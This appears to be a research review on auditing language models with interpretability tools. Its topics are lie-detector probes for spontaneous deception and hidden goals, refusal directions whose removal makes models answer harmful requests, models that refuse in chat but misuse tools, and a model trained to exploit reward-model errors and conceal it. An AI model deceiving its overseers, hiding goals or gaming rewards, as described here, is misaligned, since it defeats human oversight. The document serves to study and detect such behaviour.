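Auditors are mainly interested in models that deceive without being told to. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained a lie detector on conversations in which an AI system has embarrassing or sensitive information it ought to disclose. The detector's AUC was 0.94 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.98 for one with 70 billion. Most of the deceptive replies came from models that the researchers had instructed to deceive. The detector flagged 9% of the lies that the smaller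 model told without such an instruction, and 2% of those that the larger model told.

The overall AUC hid this because unprompted lies were rare. They made up about 9% of the smaller model's lies and 4% of the larger model's. Suppose a detector is perfect on prompted lies and can only guess on the others. Its AUC for the smaller model would be

0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.5 ≈ 0.95,

and the same sum for the larger model gives 0.98. These are almost exactly the figures that Hollinsworth and colleagues reported. An auditor who saw only an AUC of 0.98 would have no way of knowing that the detector missed nearly every lie of the kind that matters.

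They do not think this is strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. The models misled people by leaving things out, using euphemisms or adding invented details. One AI, which managed food deliveries to refugee shelters, admitted that a shipment was 40% short but also claimed to be meeting 82% of its commitments. In another case, the deceptive reply disclosed a security failure in nearly the same words as the truthful reply. Some of these replies may not count as deceptive. But a capable deceiver might well prefer lies that are hard to label, so an auditor can't simply exclude them.

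Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, directly compared the two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Some prompts instructed the model to invent or omit facts, while others only gave it a reason to. For each kind, Luikham subtracted the average activations on honest replies from the average on deceptive ones to get a direction in activation space. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine between the instructed and spontaneous directions was 0.52 for invented facts and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. In this model, the two kinds of deception seem to be related but not the same.

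A probe trained on spontaneous deception classified 98% of the instructed cases correctly. The best probe trained on instructed deception classified 89% of the spontaneous cases correctly, not far below the 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous cases. But when a probe trained on instructed deception also had to tell invention from omission, it recognised only 16% of the spontaneous inventions and 39% of the omissions.

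Luikham's probes did much better on spontaneous deception than the detector that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested. The two projects used different scenarios, and Luikham filtered the spontaneous replies before using them, which may have left clearer cases. If so, the comparison supports the view that many lies were missed because they were subtle.

Luikham also added the directions to the model's activations to see whether they changed its behaviour. Adding the direction from instructed invention raised the average invention score on the spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100. This is better evidence of a common mechanism than a probe can give, because it shows that a direction learned in one setting affects behaviour in the other. In the reverse test, the direction from spontaneous invention raised the score on honest prompts from 0 to only 22.

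The directions that changed behaviour most came from the last token of the prompt, before the model began to reply. At that point, a probe could barely predict whether the model would deceive spontaneously. The part of the activations that best reveals deception may therefore differ from the part that produces it, though Luikham studied only one model.

### Several mechanisms, or the wrong signal?

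A probe that fails on a new kind of lie may detect only one of several mechanisms for deception, or it may have learned something that merely accompanied lies in its training data. An auditor needs to know which, because they can keep the probe and add others in the first case, but have reason to doubt even its correct results in the second.

In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. The probe could have found a general signal for deception, but it may only have learned to recognise the prompt template, which was the same for every subject. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, lists four hypotheses about how models encode deception. In three of them, deception has its own pattern, which could be a single direction, several dimensions or a cone-shaped region. The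 fourth is closer to the template explanation, with probes merely tracking entropy, a measure of unpredictability.

The best evidence that probes have learned the wrong thing comes from tests in which the suspected cue accompanies true answers instead of lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked a model simple questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told it to answer in square brackets. The correct answer ignored the instruction, as "(13)", while the wrong answer followed it, as "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes they tested scored below 0.5, and some below 0.1, because they mostly rated disobedient answers as lies.

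This may explain a puzzling case from Natarajan and colleagues. They told a model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, then asked about faults in one of its aircraft. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe that responds to disobedience would also flag it, because telling the truth went against the role.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts, including cases in which the model was told to give wrong answers, so that telling the truth meant disobeying. They tested it on models playing characters such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians. When true and false answers appeared under the same character's instructions, the new probe's AUC was 0.976. One earlier probe's AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.328 on this test. The new probe was as simple as the old ones, so the earlier probes'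 failures came largely from their training data rather than from the lack of a common signal.

The new probe detects disagreement with what the model would normally say as an assistant. Von Klinski and colleagues count a model's answer as a flat-earther as a lie for safety reasons, since users see the same false claim whatever the model's reason for making it. By the standard of Smith and colleagues, a model that is openly playing a part may not be deceiving anyone. The two groups disagree about which replies a detector should flag, and improving the probe would not settle that. Other misleading cues probably remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, an earlier probe did almost perfectly on all the tests for misleading cues but scored 0.171 when the model played characters.

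### When a lie and the truth use the same words

Liars' Bench, a set of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models, contains a particularly difficult kind of lie, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question, such as one about biological weapons, although it has shown elsewhere that it does know. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested several kinds of probe on these denials in a Mistral model. Probes trained on other lies mostly scored around 0.14, while a probe trained on the denials themselves scored about 0.95.

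If the old probes had lacked the mechanism behind these lies, we would expect them to score about 0.5. Their score of 0.14 suggests that they had learned a cue that is negatively correlated with lying here. The 0.95 is not good evidence of a special mechanism for denying knowledge either. Al Zami and colleagues found that for Llama 3.3 70B, a rule that only checks whether a reply denies knowledge scores 0.916 without using any activations, because most honest replies in this dataset claim to know the answer.

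To remove this cue, Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies with exactly the same words, "I do not know the answer." Some were lies and some were true. They tried two ways of telling them apart:

- A persona direction is the difference between a model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. Three of these scored between 0.71 and 0.72. Random directions reached 0.73 on the same replies, so the persona directions had no clear value here.
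- A knowledge direction is the difference between a model's activations on questions it can answer and on questions that nobody could answer, with the same scripted denial after each. It scored 0.79.

The knowledge direction also outperformed random directions clearly on Mistral's model and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where only 34 suitable lies were available. The lies and the honest denials were answers to different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the subject of the question.

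Persona directions did better on other lies, and one scored 0.977 on a separate set of Llama's lies. Lying about what one knows may leave different traces from other lying, but adding the knowledge direction to the persona direction raised Llama's average over five datasets only from 0.899 to 0.906, which was within the margin of error.

### Models with something to hide

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide things and checked that they held the relevant beliefs. For example, a model that believed the user was a woman used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. An instruction-pair probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models, close to guessing. A probe that reads the model's answer to the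 question "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

They then used prompts instead of special training to produce one of these behaviours, hiding the user's gender. The instruction-pair probe still did badly, so it does not seem to detect this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests the training had changed the signal this probe relied on. The same drop in performance can therefore have different causes in different probes.

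Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector can help an audit even if it only detects something that tends to accompany lying. The strong hope is that a detector can justify a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence. In June 2026, they considered the weak hope plausible and the strong hope well out of reach.

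A more recent result is much more encouraging. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 conversations containing 28 families of true and false statements. They took two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, one lying and the other telling the truth, and removed the reasoning so that the text gave no clue. Their most flexible probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

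The probe was trained mostly on falsehoods that contradicted something earlier in the conversation, yet what it learned carried over to lies about a model's own goals. This makes it hard to argue that every kind of lie leaves its own unrelated trace, but it doesn't show that there is only one trace. The probe is a small neural network that reads several layers and many tokens, so it could learn one pattern for invented facts and another for false denials, and flag either.

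The number of patterns the probe uses may not matter to an auditor who only wants to catch lies. But *Telling FIBS* deliberately leaves out intentions and misleading truths, so the probe was not built to catch a model that strategically deceives people by carefully choosing which true things to tell them.

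## Are refusal and goals located in one part of a network?

Deception has an outward side, the misleading statement, and an inward side, the intention behind it. Refusal and goals let us examine these two sides separately. A reader can usually tell from a model's reply whether it refused a request, but can't identify a goal the same way, because people attribute goals to a system to make sense of what it does. The investigator's choices should therefore affect a search for goals more than a search for refusal.

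### One direction for refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that one direction in a model's activations controls this behaviour. They studied 13 openly available models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they found many candidate directions by comparing its average activations on harmful and harmless requests, then kept the one that controlled refusal best with the fewest side effects. Removing this direction made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

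They called the direction "necessary and sufficient" for refusal but left open what it represents. It might stand for refusal, harm or danger, or for nothing that has a simple name. The yoga reply fits the danger reading rather well, since the stated reason for refusing was danger. They described their work as an existence proof rather than a careful study of how best to find such a direction.

Even for refusal, someone has to decide which replies count. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". By that rule, a reply that apologised and then helped would be a refusal, so they also used a second model to judge whether each reply was harmful.

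The direction seems to affect more than refusal. With it removed, the largest model in each family scored between 1.0 and 3.5 percentage points lower on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test covers misinformation and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics models refuse to discuss.

### Several directions, or several parts of one mechanism?

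Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions with the same two effects. Strengthening such a direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should stop refusals of harmful requests while leaving replies to harmless ones almost unchanged. They found cone-shaped regions of such directions, with up to five dimensions, in every model they tested. Larger models seemed to support more dimensions. A single direction found by the same method lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less than the original kind did, so some of the earlier side effects came from the choice of direction.

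Two directions in a cone might just be different ways of influencing the same process. A common test of whether two directions are independent is whether they are at right angles, but directions at right angles can still affect each other later in the network. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (3, 2), where direction A is the first number and direction B is the second. Removing A gives (0, 2), which leaves B unchanged. But if the next layer replaces the second number with the sum of both, B becomes 5 with A present and 2 without it. Wollschläger and colleagues found that, for two refusal directions at right angles, removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

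They proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer under study,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x₋μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x₋λ, μ).

Here x stands for the activations in a normal run, x₋μ for those in a run without μ, and x₋λ for those in a run without λ. This means that removing either direction must not change how strongly the other is expressed.

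They then searched for directions that met this standard as closely as possible, and found several that each influenced refusal more than random directions did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together had a larger effect, which is hard to explain if they are all the same direction. They also asked whether the model ever uses such a direction, or whether it matters only when someone edits the activations. Changing a prompt's text could weaken one of the directions, so ordinary input can at least affect it.

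Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal, but their results also fit a single mechanism with several parts. For example, a model might refuse when the signals from several directions add up to more than some threshold. Removing one signal would leave the others unchanged but could still stop the refusal, so people could reasonably disagree about whether to count several mechanisms or one. Either way, refusal isn't located in a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues also cannot rule out that other regions of the activations influence refusal, because they optimised all their directions towards the same target replies.

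### What counts as refusing?

Models decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as when a request is incomplete, asks for something the model can't do, or assumes the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected 11 sets of such requests and computed a direction for each in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled replies to vague or impossible requests.

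So the direction an investigator finds depends on which refusals they collect. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) builds this dependence into its method by defining a representation of refusal as the difference between queries the model should refuse and queries it should answer.

When Joad and colleagues strengthened any of their 11 directions, the models refused more often, whether the request was harmful or not. The refusals differed mainly in wording. The direction from requests that treated the model as a person made it stress that it wasn't human, while the direction from incomplete requests made it say briefly that it didn't understand. Joad and colleagues compare the directions to a single control knob. Some of the similarity may come from strengthening the directions too much. At the strengths they report for Gemma, the model refused at least 92% of harmful requests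 and 93% of harmless ones, and any two interventions that make a model refuse nearly everything will look alike. But they describe much the same pattern at lower strengths.

Removing the directions revealed more of the differences between them. On the same set of harmful requests, all of which Gemma had refused, removing any single category's direction reversed at most 14.1% of the refusals, while removing a direction based on all 11 categories reversed 81.1%. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a small core of features that many kinds of refusal share, along with features specific to a topic or style, such as legal disclaimers. A simple intervention can therefore control a behaviour that a more complicated set of parts produces.

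A model can also refuse in words and still act. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models each request in three forms: in a plain chat, with tools (such as one for changing a student's grade), and with the same tools but more pressure to comply. Even without the added pressure, the models used a tool in a forbidden way for 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat, depending on the model. An auditor who defined refusal as a reply that declines would have recorded all of these requests as refused.

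In four of the five models, the refusal direction was less active when tools were available. Low activity predicted forbidden tool use in all five, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86. But when Gupta and colleagues restored the direction to its level in chat, they prevented 13% to 90% of the forbidden uses, mostly because the model stopped using tools at all. They conclude that the direction is useful for monitoring but too blunt for control.

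In Gupta and colleagues' Qwen and Gemma models, removing the direction even made refusals in chat more frequent. This may not be a failure to replicate the 2024 result, because the two teams chose their directions by different rules. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate direction that controlled refusal best. Gupta and colleagues took theirs from whichever of the network's middle layers showed the largest difference between harmful and harmless requests. That layer may not provide the direction that best controls refusal.

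### When a harmful request doesn't trigger refusal

If the direction were the whole refusal mechanism, it should work wherever the model understands the request. In 2025, X. Wang and colleagues reported that a direction computed from English requests controlled refusal almost perfectly in other languages. Ivanova (2026) notes in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that only one of the 14 languages in that study, Yoruba, clearly lacked the digital resources developers need to train good models.

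Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (*Minionese*, July 2026) tested three models in 18 languages. They matched each harmful request with a harmless one of similar structure, translated both, and measured the gap between them along the main refusal direction, which they derived mostly from English. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the gap was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in other languages. In all three models, it was close to zero for the languages with the least training data, including Zulu and Guaraní. Secondary refusal directions separated the requests less well and often had negative gaps outside English, even though the search for directions had favored those that worked in many languages.

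Ifebi and colleagues trace the failure to earlier stages of processing. In the languages with the least data, the activations barely distinguished harmful from harmless requests, which left little signal to activate the refusal direction. In languages with somewhat more data, such as Turkish and Hindi, a probe could still detect harmful requests with an AUC of at least 0.85 in most layers, but the models often answered them anyway because too little of this information reached the refusal direction.

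These measurements of separation don't show what would happen if someone strengthened the direction. Ivanova tried this in Qwen 2.5 14B and found that the English direction could cause refusals even in languages where the model seldom refused by itself. Strengthening it cut the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik requests had no reliable effect in any language tested, presumably because the model hardly distinguished harmful from harmless requests in those two languages. The separation between them was 0.356 in English and 0.046 in Bashkir, on a scale from 0 (overlap) to 1 (complete separation). Ivanova concludes that the refusal direction is universal only to a degree.

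### Control without the whole mechanism

In a smoke alarm, a wire runs from the sensor to the siren. Cutting the wire silences the alarm and sending a current through it sets the alarm off, but the wire doesn't detect smoke. If a fire produces a kind of smoke that the sensor misses, the alarm stays silent even though the wire works.

A direction can likewise control refusal, in the sense that changing it while the rest of the network stays in place changes whether the model refuses. Calling the direction "the refusal mechanism" is a much stronger claim, because the mechanism also has to include whatever detects that a request is harmful and whatever turns that detection into a reply. The multilingual results suggest that detection can fail while the direction keeps much of its effect on refusal.

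On English prompts, the refusal direction does well on the three experiments that Craver and colleagues use to identify a component. Blocking it prevents refusal, stimulating it produces refusal without a harmful request, and harmful requests activate it. By their standard, it is a component in many models, but these results give no reason to think it is the only one.

What someone needs to understand about refusal depends on their purpose. A developer who wants a model to refuse more often may need to understand only the part of the network that carries the refusal signal. An auditor who wants to predict whether the model will refuse a request in an unfamiliar language, or with unfamiliar tools, also needs to understand how the model detects which requests to refuse. An accurate report on the signal could badly mislead someone who read it as a report on detection.

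### Why actions don't reveal goals

We predict what people will do by treating them as rational agents with beliefs and desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. Smith and colleagues apply it to language models, as many users already do. For example, a programmer may say a model is confused because it thinks the project uses a different software tool, and then fix the problem by correcting that belief in the prompt.

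We can often infer a person's belief, desire or action if we know the other two. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella to work. If we know that she wants to stay dry, we can infer that she expects rain. If we know that she expects a clear day, we should look for another desire, such as returning the umbrella to a colleague. If we know neither, we can't infer what she wants from the umbrella alone.

The same thing happens when a coding model deletes a failing test. It may believe the test is faulty and want correct code, or it may believe the test is sound and want the program to appear to pass. Either pair of belief and desire explains the action, and so does any other pair in which the belief makes up for a change in the desire. Observing more actions helps only if the pairs would lead to different actions in some of the observed cases.

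We can usually guess what an animal wants, so we can use its actions to infer its beliefs. Smith and colleagues mention feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating as reasonable guesses. We have no such list for language models. One could say that a model wants to reduce its training error, but this is like saying that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness. Both claims describe the process that shaped the behaviour, and may have little to do with anything the animal or the model represents.

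Experiments could narrow the possibilities by changing a model's beliefs while keeping its goals fixed. This is hard because a new prompt may not change the belief, but instead lead the model to play a role or give it a reason to mislead. Models that only converse provide particularly weak evidence. We often learn what people believe by comparing what they say with what they do, but with these models we can observe only what they say. Smith and colleagues suggest that software agents may be easier to interpret because their actions can contradict their words.

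Whether a goal has a location also depends on what we mean by a goal. Some philosophers hold that an agent has a belief only if something inside it represents what it believes. Smith and colleagues judge beliefs by how well they predict behaviour, so for them such a representation may be enough but isn't required. If we extend this to goals, a system could reliably pursue a goal that no part of it stores. An auditor who looked for a stored goal and found none would then have shown only that the system had no goal in the sense that requires a representation.

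### The cheese and the corner

In small systems, researchers have more control over the possible goals. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network of 3.5 million parameters that moves through a maze. Other researchers had trained it by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner, so going to the cheese and going to the top right required nearly the same moves. Mini and colleagues then examined mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

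The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the route to the cheese separated from the route to the top right. Always guessing that the network would go to the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. Using three measures of distance raised this to 82.4%. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when the straight-line distance to it was shorter, even after accounting for the number of steps. The researchers concluded that the network has several goals and that the situation affects which one it pursues. One could also describe it as having a single rule, to head for the top right unless there is cheese nearby. The two descriptions can predict the same moves, so the number of goals depends partly on which description one uses.

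About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids called channels, each roughly corresponding to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and picked out 11 that seemed to track the cheese. To test this, they replaced those channels' activations with activations from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, the cheese's location.

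Mini and colleagues could also redirect the network by raising one of the 32,768 activations, after which it often went to the matching part of the maze. They scored these edits by how likely the network was to follow the path to a chosen square, averaged over the steps. On small mazes, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so they inferred that the network has other ways of seeking cheese that they hadn't found. They could infer this only because they could compare their edits with moving the cheese itself.

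It is less clear that Mini and colleagues found a goal. The 11 channels record where the cheese is, which sounds more like a belief than a desire. A hungry person who hears that the food has moved to another room will go there without changing her goal. Mini and colleagues also computed the difference in activations between mazes with and without cheese. Subtracting this pattern made the network seek cheese less, often as if the cheese weren't there. This too could be a change in what the network perceives. Adding the pattern had no effect on cheese-seeking, though we might expect extra desire to increase it. Adding a similar pattern linked to the top-right corner did draw the network towards that corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away.

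Most of these findings come from one of 15 networks that the original researchers trained with different cheese regions. Mini and colleagues checked the distance statistics on the others and found them mostly consistent.

### Plans in Sokoban

A plan is easier to verify than a goal, because an observer can see whether the agent carries it out. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. The designers hadn't given the network any explicit means of predicting the results of its moves.

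Bush and colleagues defined a planning agent in advance as one that forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide what it does. They then guessed that such an agent might use two concepts for each square of the board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either could also be "never". They trained probes to predict these from the activations at the matching position. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, and the predicted moves usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

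To test whether the routes guided the agent, they built 200 levels in which it could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Left alone, the agent took the short option. They then altered the activations to rule out the short option and suggest the first step of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long option. They repeated this at each of the network's three layers:

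| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer walk for the agent | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Longer route for a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |

Interventions with random patterns of similar size succeeded between 4% and 34% of the time on average, though in some cases the success rate varied greatly between patterns. The plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, as we would expect if it was using the time to search.

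In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a similar Sokoban network and explained more of the process. They found channels that store future pushes in a particular direction. Connections between these channels extend a route forwards from the box and backwards from the target. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, which lets an alternative emerge. The two teams share a member, so the studies aren't fully independent, but their accounts agree well.

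Bush and colleagues saw similar planning on boards with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared. They also report evidence of planning in a network with a different design and in a simple version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

In all the successful interventions, the agent still put the boxes on the targets. The researchers changed how it pursued its goal but not the goal itself. An auditor could learn a lot from such a plan, because the end of a planned route shows what result the agent is about to produce. It doesn't show whether the agent wants that result for its own sake or as a step towards something else.

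### How much does the definition contribute?

For refusal, the investigator chooses which requests to compare, how to recognise a refusal and how to select a direction. These choices change the result, but anyone can check them by reading the model's replies. Gupta and colleagues computed the direction a second way, by comparing harmful requests that a model refused with harmful requests that it answered. The cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.69 to 0.86 across the five models. The two definitions seem to pick out largely, but not exactly, the same thing.

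Bush and colleagues made more choices, because they had to define planning and guess which concepts the agent would use to plan. If they had guessed badly, the probes would probably have failed to predict the agent's moves, or the interventions would have failed to change them. But someone with a stricter definition of planning could accept every measurement and still deny that the agent plans.

Definitions matter most for goals. In the maze, the researchers could identify the cheese and the corner as candidate goals because they knew how the network had learned. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a system closer to those that auditors face, a language model that has to reach a particular square on a grid. Here too, the researchers supplied the goal. They point out that behavioural tests compare an agent's actions with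 a candidate goal, and that an agent with different goals could act the same way when this was useful to it. The model also reacted to features of the grid that looked like goals but were irrelevant to its task, so even with a stated goal, its behaviour wasn't a fully reliable guide to what it was pursuing.

Nobody has a complete list of the goals a commercial language model might have. An auditor who looks for five possible goals may get a correct answer about each and never consider a sixth. Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment by training a model to have a chosen objective, then testing whether auditors who haven't been told the objective can find it.

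## Do auditors find what they look for?

An auditor who hasn't been told a model's objective can't tilt the investigation towards it. Auditors of commercial models are seldom in this position, because they usually start from a list of dangers. Their expectations can affect the result at four steps:

| Step | Likely error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the phenomenon | Missing a mechanism that isn't on the list | Use a method that needs no list, or test auditors on a model with a problem they haven't been told about |
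| Choosing contrasting examples | False discovery of a cue that merely accompanies the behaviour | Test examples in which the cue and the behaviour come apart |
| Labelling the result | False discovery, because a real pattern gets the wrong name | Use the label to predict the effect of an intervention |
| Stopping the search | Missing a mechanism by stopping early, or a false discovery by searching until something turns up | Fix the plan in advance, and run the same search where there is nothing to find |

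Some lie detectors learned to recognise disobedience because lies and disobedience occurred together in their training examples. Anthropic's label for one feature, "unsafe and risky code", was sensible but gave the wrong prediction when researchers varied the feature. An auditor may also overlook a backup circuit by stopping at the first convincing one. But an auditor who keeps trying new settings, without a fixed plan like Mahale's, will eventually find something in any network.

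### Sentiment in a network that has learned nothing

Researchers can measure false discoveries by analysing a network that cannot contain the mechanism they are looking for. Méloux and colleagues took BERT, an early Google language model, and replaced its learned weights with random numbers. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for activation patterns that correlated with whether a review was positive or negative. Some correlations passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

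Luck easily explains that result. If we test many patterns at a 5% threshold, about one in twenty will pass by chance, and the researchers had deliberately left out the standard correction for this. But a probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than guessing, which is harder to attribute to luck. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a sentence with "awful" produces different activations from one with "superb", and a classifier can learn the difference. The probe detects something real about the sentences, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network has learned to represent sentiment.

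Méloux and colleagues therefore compare each result with what the same method finds in randomised networks:

1. Train a probe on the real network and record its accuracy.
2. Randomise the network, train a new probe and record its accuracy. Do this *B* times.
3. Calculate *p* = (1 + the number of random networks whose probe did at least as well) / (*B* + 1).

A small *p* means randomised networks rarely do as well as the real one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just below a 5% threshold.

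They applied this test to the real BERT with 100 randomised copies. Probes on every layer predicted sentiment far better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies, although the later layers trended in that direction. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. In a third experiment, probes read the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model. The model's initial representations of the words accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

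The comparison isolates what the network's training adds to what the input already supplies. It doesn't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. Someone who only wants to monitor sentiment could still use the probe, because they don't need to know whether the information came from the words or the training. An auditor also can't use the comparison to choose between two circuits that both do better than chance, or to correct a wrong label.

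Auditors also have to choose what to randomise. Randomising the whole network tests whether training made any difference, while randomising one block tests whether that block made any. An auditor who suspects that a particular round of training made a model deceptive would learn more by comparing the model before and after that round.

### Features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on randomised versions of the same models. They scored the resulting features with a common automated method, in which a language model reads texts that activate a feature, describes the feature, and then tries to identify from the description which words in other texts activate it.

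In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, but in smaller models the randomised networks scored lower. The researchers also tried a control that represented a word with new random numbers each time it occurred. Scores fell to about chance, so the features in the randomised networks seem to depend on consistent differences between words.

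Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. Features in the randomised networks mostly responded to one or a few words, while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety of words, as we would expect if they stood for something more abstract. An auditor who finds a "deception feature" should therefore check whether it is active when someone deceives without using any of the usual words. A feature that responds only to the word "deceive" could be found and accurately described even in a randomised network.

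Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. Their restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing facts through features. These similar scores are weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than they seem, because one of the restricted versions still had plenty of room to learn. It only had to keep each direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 to a random starting point, so a direction could still have a cosine of 0.6 to a meaningful direction at right angles to that starting point.

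Their other experiment is more worrying for audits. They built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the best recovered 43%. A model that deceives people only occasionally might well have a deception feature too rare for these tools to find.

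### Describing activations without naming a concept

Auditors could avoid naming a danger in advance by using a tool that describes whatever is in the activations. Anthropic's translator from activations into English is meant to do this. It is a natural language autoencoder, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how it works:

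1. Take an activation from one layer of the model under study, at one point in a text.
2. Feed it to a copy of the model, the verbaliser, which writes a few short passages describing it.
3. Give only those passages to another copy, the reconstructor, which tries to reproduce the original activation.
4. Adjust both copies to bring the reconstruction closer to the original.

They score the result as

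1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation).

Perfect reconstruction would score 1, and the versions they tested reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Nobody tells the verbaliser to look for deception. The score doesn't require it to write readable English either, because the two copies could develop a private code. In some early experiments, the text turned into gibberish while the score kept improving. The researchers therefore first trained the verbaliser on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of ordinary texts. They admit that their prompt "leads the witness", since it asked Claude to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each text. During the main training, they also penalised the verbaliser for departing too far from what it had learned from the summaries.

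### Auditing a model with a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025 for auditing exercises. The model had been trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which described 52 errors supposedly common to all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, reward models were said to give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal that it was doing so. To win the exercise, an auditor has to discover that the model knows it is exploiting reward models' errors, and noticing a symptom such as the chocolate is not enough.

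The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the exercise. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent won 12–15% of the time with the new tool but without access to the training data. Without the tool, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then ran the tool over the reply and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases.

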